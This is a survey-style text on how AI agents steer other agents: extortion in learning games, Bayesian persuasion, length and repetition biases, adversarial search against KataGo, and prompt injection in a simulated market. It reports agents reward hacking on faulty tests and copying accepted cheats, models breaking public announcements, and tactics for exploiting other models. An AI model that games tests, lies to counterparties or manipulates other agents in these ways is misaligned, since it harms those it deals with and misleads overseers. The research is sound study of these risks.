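Training runs in trials of five episodes, each 20 rounds long, with five copies of the game running in parallel. The ordinary learner updates its weights after every episode, using reinforcement learning to earn more per episode. The shaper updates its weights only at the end of the trial, to raise its total over all five episodes. Training can therefore reward the shaper for giving up points in the first episode if that changes how the learner plays in later ones.

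The two agents also receive different prompts. The learner's prompt contains the rules, the payoffs and the result of the last round. The shaper's prompt adds a count of each outcome so far in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The shaper has no access to the learner's weights or learning rule, and can follow the learner's progress only through these counts.

The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 5.

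| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper nearly always defected and the learner nearly always cooperated. The researchers repeated the experiment with learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Shapers averaged 3.97 out of a possible 4 against these three kinds of learner.

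In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. The only safe strategy is to play at random, but the learner became so predictable that the shaper won nearly every round. In chicken, if only one player swerves, it earns 1 and the player that goes straight earns 3. If neither swerves, both lose 5. When two ordinary learners played each other, one ended up always swerving, but which one varied from run to run. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, which left the learner to swerve.

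### More than extortion could achieve

The prisoner's dilemma result goes beyond extortion. With these payoffs, even the greediest extortioner can't average more than about 3.67 against a player who always cooperates. An extorted player always earns more by cooperating than by defecting, but this learner learned a strategy that earned it 0.10 when constant defection would have guaranteed it at least 1.

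During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew it gradually. The learner may have kept cooperating during this last stage because it rarely tried defecting by then, so it had little evidence that defecting would raise its score. The shaper had to cooperate for longer with learners that defected more at the start. The final scores come from games played after training ended, so it is unclear whether the learner would have recovered with more updates.

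The researchers tested whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt could explain its success. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes in the current episode, and both learners still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. The count alone was not enough, which suggests that the shaper succeeded because of its longer horizon, with memory and training that span several of the learner's updates.

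Garcia Segura and colleagues also favored the shaper by tuning its training settings separately for different games and opponents, while the learners mostly kept the same settings. The result also varied with the wording of the prompt. When the payoffs appeared as a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. The shaper still had a large advantage, but a real counterparty might differ from the training opponent in many ways besides prompt wording.

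### Shaping that helps both sides

In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player that hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare is safer but earns fewer points. Two ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, earning 1 point each. When a learner played with a shaper instead, both hunted stags in every run, and the learner earned about three times as much as it did with another learner. The shaper was only maximizing its own payoff, but in this game the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for the learner.

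For the last row of the table, the researchers changed only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, raising it from 3 to 6. The shaper taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The learner earned 2.86, compared with 0.10 against a shaper with the usual payoffs and 1.00 against another ordinary learner. Whether a shaper helps or harms its counterparty therefore depends on what the shaper's principal rewards, which the counterparty usually can't see.

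### Agents with fixed weights

The learners in ShapeLLM updated their weights after every 20 rounds. Deployed agents normally adapt only through their context and any notes they keep, although a developer might later train them on records of their negotiations.

An agent that adapts only in this way can still be extorted. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found this with small recurrent networks in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They first trained a network on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against thousands of randomly generated strategies. It learned to work out which kind of opponent it faced and switch to a good response within the game. They then froze its weights and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to extort the first, using its tendency to adapt to push it into one-sided cooperation.

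The extortioner's gain depended on the training method. Mutual cooperation yielded 1 per round in this experiment. Networks trained with one method averaged about 0.9 against their frozen opponent, and those trained with another averaged about 1.25.

Two extortioners that Weis and colleagues trained against each other moved toward mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson's extortioners would have been stuck in mutual defection because their strategies never change. These networks adapted to each other's pressure, and each had learned to play so that the other scored more by cooperating. With one of the two training methods, however, some pairs later fell back into defection. The networks also had to adapt to their opponent within the game. When the researchers told them in advance whom they were facing, so that they had nothing to infer, training ended in mutual defection.

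A counterparty can steer an agent more slowly, by influencing the notes it keeps. Suppose a seller's agent records how each negotiation went, and a regular buyer usually pays 75 for an item it values at 90. The buyer walks away from two purchases, giving up a gain of 15 each time. If the agent then notes that the buyer refuses to pay 75, and settles for 60 from then on, the buyer gains 30 per purchase. The buyer recovers its loss after two purchases and is 15 better off on each later one than it was at the old price. The plan fails if the seller's agent draws a different conclusion, such as that this buyer isn't worth its time. The notes can also be wrong, as the poker-playing agents' notes often were.

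### How language models respond to another player's conduct

Steering another agent through repeated play relies on that agent adapting in a predictable direction. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They tended to open by cooperating, punish defection and forgive some of it. They gained ground more slowly against classical strategies that adapt, which the researchers take as a hint that the models have exploitable habits.

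In some games, the opponent switched strategy partway through. According to the results table, the best model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust, while ten human players needed 5.4. But the paper's introduction says that models adapt more slowly than people. If the payoffs in the table are averages per round, they are also higher than the rules allow for the cooperation rates next to them. The experiment is reasonable evidence that models react to a change, but not of how quickly they do so.

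In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured how often each of 25 models cooperated right after the other player had cooperated, and how often right after the other player had defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 points |
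| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 points |

The reasoning from the LOLA example applies here. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a player gains more in the next round than it gives up if the difference is above 67 points, and never does if it is below 25. A payoff-maximizing agent would therefore cooperate with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro and defect against the other two. A learning opponent would likewise learn to cooperate with the first two models, much as it would with tit-for-tat, and to defect against Llama 3.3 70B. These predictions are rough because Affonso pooled ten kinds of cooperation game, and a model that cooperates after cooperation may be responding to the whole history and not just the last move.

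The models also differed in how they ended a ten-round game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. An opponent that knows this can defect in round nine without being punished for it, because Gemini 3 Pro will defect in round ten anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, so an opponent should cooperate with it until that round and only then defect. Each of these stronger models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so small gaps between their results are weak evidence of a real difference.

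None of this requires the model to maximize its payoff, and current models often don't. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round a player can add 4 units, 2 units or nothing to a shared pool. Unless the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players risk losing everything they kept. An equal share of that target is 20 units per player.

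In some games, a model's five partners were programs that always gave nothing, so the pool could never reach 120. In others, the partners always gave the maximum, so the pool reached 120 without the model's contribution. A player that knew what its partners would do would give nothing in either case.

| Model | Units given when partners give nothing | Units given when partners give the maximum |
|---|---|---|
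| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Some of this giving is sensible, because a model needs a few rounds to find out what its partners do. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave 8 to 16 units per game after the outcome was certain. Part of that may come from faulty arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the pool's running total.

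For the four models other than Grok 4.20, the partners' conduct explained 69% to 92% of the variation in giving, while the risk of losing everything explained at most 5%. The models therefore responded to their partners, but in different directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more with generous partners than with partners who gave nothing, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave less. When asked separately, three of the five models could mostly identify the more profitable strategy, but answering correctly barely changed how they played.

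This makes classic extortion less dependable against such models, since extortion relies on the other player moving toward higher payoffs. It also makes extortion less necessary, because a counterparty that knows Qwen3-235B gives even more when others give nothing can just give nothing.

A steering agent can train against a copy of the model instead of working out these habits by reasoning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights stayed fixed. The two repeatedly divided coins that were worth ten times as much to whichever model held the better rock-paper-scissors hand. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take a growing share at the large one's expense. It also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though that result comes from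 a single training run. The same kind of training failed against an agent that was built to reciprocate, using a method called Advantage Alignment.

The agents could exchange a message before each division, so the small model could influence the other agent through what it said as well as how it played. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, went along with it.

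## Persuading another model through messages and selected information

A lie, such as the claim that scissors beat rock, fails as soon as the receiving agent checks it. The sender can also influence the receiver's decision by choosing which true facts it learns, and checking those facts won't reveal what was left out. In theory, doing this well requires knowing how the receiver decides. In many experiments with language models, however, messages influenced the receiver even though the sender knew almost nothing about it.

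### A prosecutor who never lies

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the theory of *Bayesian persuasion* in 2011. In their best-known example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the judge wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone.

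The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which tests to order, and must report the result whatever it is. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. A less accurate one works better for the prosecutor. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge works out that an implicated defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor has made no false statement.

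This evidence does not make the judge more accurate overall. Acquitting everyone would have been correct in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge is still right in 70 cases, made up of 30 convictions and 40 acquittals.

The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts, so the prosecutor passes the earlier test of whether a counterparty would concede even if it fully knew the other side's method. A receiver that doesn't know how the sender chose the facts is worse off. A seller's agent might quote five real, favorable reviews and leave out twenty bad ones, and a buyer's agent that treats the five as typical will pay too much.

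### What the sender has to know

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) sets out the theory formally. A sender and a receiver both know in advance the probability of each state ω, such as guilty or innocent. The sender publicly commits to a rule π(*s* | ω), which gives the chance of sending signal *s* in state ω. The receiver updates its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

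The receiver's beliefs after the signal must average to its original belief. In the example, the judge ends up thinking guilt is 50% likely in 60 of 100 cases and 0% likely in the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor therefore can't make the judge more suspicious on average, but can bring the judge's belief exactly to the threshold for conviction in as many cases as possible. If the prior probability of guilt is μ and the judge convicts at a higher threshold *t*, the best achievable conviction rate is μ/*t*.

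To reach that rate, the prosecutor has to know both numbers. The table shows what happens if the prosecutor designs the investigation for a 50% threshold but the judge uses a different one.

| Judge's actual threshold | Best possible conviction rate | Conviction rate with an investigation designed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |

A sender that is unsure of the threshold should offer stronger evidence than it thinks it needs, because a prosecutor who underestimates how strict the judge is loses every conviction, while overestimating loses only some.

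### Language models as senders

Cheng and You tested how well language models persuade each other about claims from debate websites and similar sources. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7. The sender then argued for the claim, either in one message or over three rounds. The table shows the average change in the receiver's rating over 475 cases.

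| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Cheng and You attribute the larger gains over three rounds to senders adapting their strategy. They also found that stronger models varied their messages more from round to round. But over three rounds a receiver reads three messages instead of one, which could raise its rating even if the sender ignored the receiver's replies.

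They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the receiver's rating. Training raised its average gain against Llama-3.1-8B from 0.21 to 0.38 when it had three rounds, but only from −0.01 to 0.03 when it had one. The training also helped against receivers the model had never practiced on. With the better of two training methods, its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B.

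The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Before any training, the 3B model moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points, slightly more than the 1.27 points by which the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. An agent that can choose its receiver might gain more from finding one that is easy to persuade than from improving its arguments.

Unlike the prosecutor, these senders did not commit in advance to a rule for what they would reveal. The scores measure persuasion in general, so a sender could earn a high one with good arguments that would work on anyone.

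### Persuasion with and without knowledge of the target

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which generic arguments fail. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target knows five. The target initially prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If the target learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's favorite, but if it learns everything, it switches to the remaining proposal.

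Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target prefers C and cares about safety and speed. The persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, and not mention the advantages of B. To choose those two facts, the persuader has to know what the target values and already knows. It could see this information in the "revealed" version of the game but had to ask for it in the "hidden" version.

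The first target was a program that considered only the facts and its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information, and appeals to emotion or authority had no effect on it. In two further experiments, the targets were people with either assigned values or their own. The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, got the target to choose their proposal.

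| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Revealing facts at random would persuade the program at most about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the program knew and valued. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Revealing too much loses the game, because a fully informed program chooses the wrong proposal. When o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it won 65% of games, so its poor results otherwise came from failing to collect that information.

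o3 no longer needed the information to persuade people. In the hidden version with assigned values, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same conversations, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of them. Almost all of o3's success with people therefore came from something the program did not respond to.

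People with assigned values never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so this result doesn't mean that o3 tricked them. When two proposals tied, the program always kept its original choice, while people may have been willing to switch to the one the persuader wanted. People also volunteered information.

The results with people come from small samples, and the 94% is based on only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also point out that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly or because the program gave so little feedback, rather than because it can't reason about other minds. Even so, an agent that wins an argument may not have an accurate model of the agent it persuaded, and the same is true of agents that negotiate a good price.

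### Reading the target's reactions

A persuader can also look for signs in the conversation that its messages are working. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, did this with linear probes that read a model's internal activity, like those of Sobotka and colleagues. They trained the probes on the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, using only about 100 conversations for each category. After every turn, the probes estimated whether the persuasion was succeeding, what personality the target had, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

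In conversations written by GPT models, the probes separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion attempts perfectly by the second-to-last turn. In real conversations between people about donating to charity, they were most accurate around the middle, where most of the persuading happened. In one of their errors, the target refused to donate but wished the other person a nice day, and the probe classified the friendly goodbye as successful persuasion.

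Llama-3.2-3B processed transcripts of these conversations but did not take part in them. A steering agent could therefore run such a probe on its own copy of a small model, without access to the counterparty's internal activity. No experiment has yet shown that using such a probe makes an agent more persuasive.

### Length, repetition and skill

Unlike the program in Moore and colleagues' game, language models respond to more than the relevant facts. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice exam question. Some persuaders were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The target switched to the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when it saw only the persuader's final argument, and 65.8% of the time when it also saw the persuader's thinking.

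Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thinking with other text to find out why it helped.

| What the target saw in addition to the argument | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

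Most of the persuasive effect came from length, and repetition worked better than reasoning. Content still mattered somewhat, because an argument was less persuasive with thinking that didn't match it than with no thinking. A persuader that knows about this bias can exploit it by repeating its conclusion, without knowing anything about the particular target.

Stronger persuaders had little advantage on the exam questions, while weaker targets were clearly easier to persuade. Letting targets think before answering reduced successful persuasion by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader's thinking was hidden, and by 10.4 points when it was visible. Models were also persuaded more often on matters of opinion than on exam questions, where they could compare the argument with what they already knew.

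A judge or a negotiator has to respond to good arguments, so resisting every argument isn't a good policy. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), language models decided 15 hard legal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, on which the real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. For each decision, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, with the two written by different advocates.

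Each advocate appeared at random on either side of a case, so a judge that decided purely on the merits would choose each of them about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are how many cases each advocate won, and *n* is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is 0.25.

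All 20 judges favored some advocates over others. Across all pairings, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the range was 63% to 90%. The nonreasoning version of DeepSeek 3.1 was the most persuadable judge on this measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the least.

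A low score can also come from a bad judge. A judge that always sided with whoever spoke first would score close to zero, and Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some of the models with low scores had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest scores, though one would not expect it to have the most independent judgment.

The advocates wrote their arguments without knowing which judge would read them, and every judge read the same arguments. An advocate could therefore win 90% of its cases against another without modeling the judge. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because better legal arguments should win more often. But when Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, most judges' scores changed little. If the weaker advocates had lost mainly because they missed important points, the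 summary should have narrowed the gap.

### Influence by example

Agents that work together also see what others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular test inputs and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

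Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
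| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 44% of cases when it saw no examples of cheating, probably because it had read a sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that had an empty record and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

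When the cheater also posted a message endorsing its approach, about as many agents cheated (53 of 84, compared with 54 without the message). Approval by the system had a much larger effect. Adding a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also learn from the record a method that passes the test.

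An honest warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating to 20% when the record had no labels. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. An agent that wants to influence a group this way therefore benefits from acting before anyone objects.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always continue. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

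These agents were teammates with the same task. An agent might be more suspicious of an example set by a counterparty with opposing interests, but the experiments don't test that.

### One stubborn agent in a network

A single agent can also win over a group by refusing to change its mind. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how opinions change in groups of people. In each round, an agent's new opinion is

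*b*(*t* + 1) = γ*s* + (1 − γ)[α*b*(*t*) + (1 − α)*n*(*t*)]

Here *b*(*t*) is its current opinion, *s* is its original one, and *n*(*t*) is the average opinion of its neighbors, weighted by how much it trusts each of them. The number γ is how strongly it holds on to its original opinion, and α is how slowly it updates its current one.

If γ is 0, α is 0.5, and the agent's only neighbor never changes its opinion, the agent moves halfway toward the neighbor's opinion every round and ends up agreeing completely. This is the halfway seller's rule applied to opinions, with the neighbor corresponding to the buyer who keeps offering 50. If γ is 0.2, the agent stops two-thirds of the way to the neighbor's opinion.

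Abedini and colleagues tested this with groups of six language model agents that discussed a question for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, was instructed to defend a wrong answer and rebut the others, but was given no information about their instructions or beliefs. The researchers counted how many agents switched from the right answer to the wrong one on questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. An attacker at the center of a star-shaped network, where all messages passed through it, converted 65% of agents on average. It converted 33% in a network where every agent could talk to every other agent, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star.

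The researchers fitted the equation to each discussion afterward. With data from only the rounds up to the seventh, the equation predicted opinions in the last three rounds well for most models, explaining between 77% and 97% of the variation. Opinions tend to settle within ten rounds, which makes the last rounds easier to predict.

In idw's September 2026 press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, Samira Abedini describes an open network in which several companies' agents work together. One company could gain an advantage by configuring its agent to insist on a particular decision, without having to hack the other agents, change their instructions or model how they decide. Knowing which agent is at the center of the network would help the company more than modeling the others.

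### When a message deserves belief

A receiver should believe a message more only to the extent that the sender is more likely to send it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a buyer's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a seller will walk away, and the seller announces that this is its final offer. If sellers who are about to leave say this 90% of the time and other sellers say it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If every seller says it, the probability stays at 50%.

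Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff or bind the sender. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models keep their word when their messages are cheap talk. Five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote a plan, publicly announced what it would do, saw all the announcements, and then acted.

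How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of them in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, but 61.9% in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice for the group. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the effort game and 96.7% in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. A model's honesty in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

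In the settings where models broke their word most often, their private plans had already described over 90% of the breaches. A counterparty normally can't see these plans, and they may not reflect what drives the model's choice.

Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt the other players. In the restaurant game, each player earns 3 points if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 points each. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00. An agent facing either model would have learned more from that model's past orders than from its announcements.

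A model's past behavior can also become a poor guide to what it will do next. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game but only 6% in the second. In the game about sacrifice, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% by the fifth.

The consequences were more serious when different models played together, because some treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. Shi and colleagues report payoff differences of up to 5.00 points between models in the same group. These differences appeared in the first round, lasted through all ten, and did not shrink when the outnumbered model announced last, after hearing the others.

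Unverified messages, or cheap talk, can affect how models behave. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small open models in four kinds of repeated game, with or without a one-sentence message exchanged before each move. The models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also chose the mutually beneficial move more often and earned more.

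Most of that change came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which had switched back and forth almost every round. The average reduction was 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 8.3 for Falcon 3 7B. The experiment measured how steadily the models played, not whether they did what they said. Steadier play also doesn't make a model easier to predict, since an opponent could already have predicted the next move of a Qwen agent that switched every round.

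## Searching for arguments that another agent handles badly

A sender can find messages or offers that persuade a receiver without working out how the receiver decides, by trying many of them on a copy of the receiver and keeping the ones that work. The halfway seller from earlier has a floor of 40 and faces a buyer who values the item at 90. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's rule but has a copy of the seller could try holding its offer at 60, 50, 41 and 35. The copy sells at the first three prices and refuses the last. The buyer then offers the real seller 41 and gains 49. Because the failed attempt at 35 was made on the copy, it didn't lose the buyer the real sale.

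A copy of a public model lacks the counterparty's private instructions, such as the floor of 40, so a tactic found using the copy has to work under a range of instructions.

A searcher can succeed by trying many tactics, even if each one rarely works. If each of 1,000 tactics independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A single success can be luck, though, so the searcher has to retest successful tactics before relying on them. If 30,000 tactics all had the same 0.5% chance, about 150 would succeed on the first try, and on average fewer than one of those would succeed again on the second.

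### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best-studied case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for the preferred move in any position, and it used those moves when looking ahead. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

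The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

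A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched KataGo, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The trick also worked on the unpatched KataGo, even when it examined a huge number of positions before each move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no look-ahead) | 100% | 1,000 |
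| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. General skill explained nearly all of the results in the bargaining tournaments, but it does not explain the adversary's wins over KataGo, because the adversary loses to human amateurs.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the new version, even when the new version examined 4,096 positions per move.

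In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others, and trained new adversaries against each. In the table, the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defense | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary, then training KataGo to beat it | 42% |
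| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used some form of the ring trick. Another adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This adversary won less often when KataGo looked further ahead.

The defenses did make attacks require more computing power. One new adversary, trained with under 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack but hard to withstand an opponent that keeps searching.

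### Speed and manipulation in a simulated market

An agent in a negotiation can write almost anything, so it has far more possible moves to search through than a Go player. Researchers have often started with tactics that people already use on each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

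In one experiment, a customer's agent received proposals from three businesses. Every model preferred the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business could discover this preference just by varying how fast it replies.

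Taking the first of several equally good offers does the customer no harm unless a better offer arrives later, and other results suggest that this happens. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents who contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get a poor offer first and accept it. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, so confusion from the longer list may also have contributed.

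Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses manipulative descriptions containing fake credentials, false claims of popularity, scares about competitors, or one of two kinds of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. Prompt injection often made GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also worked on the two small models.

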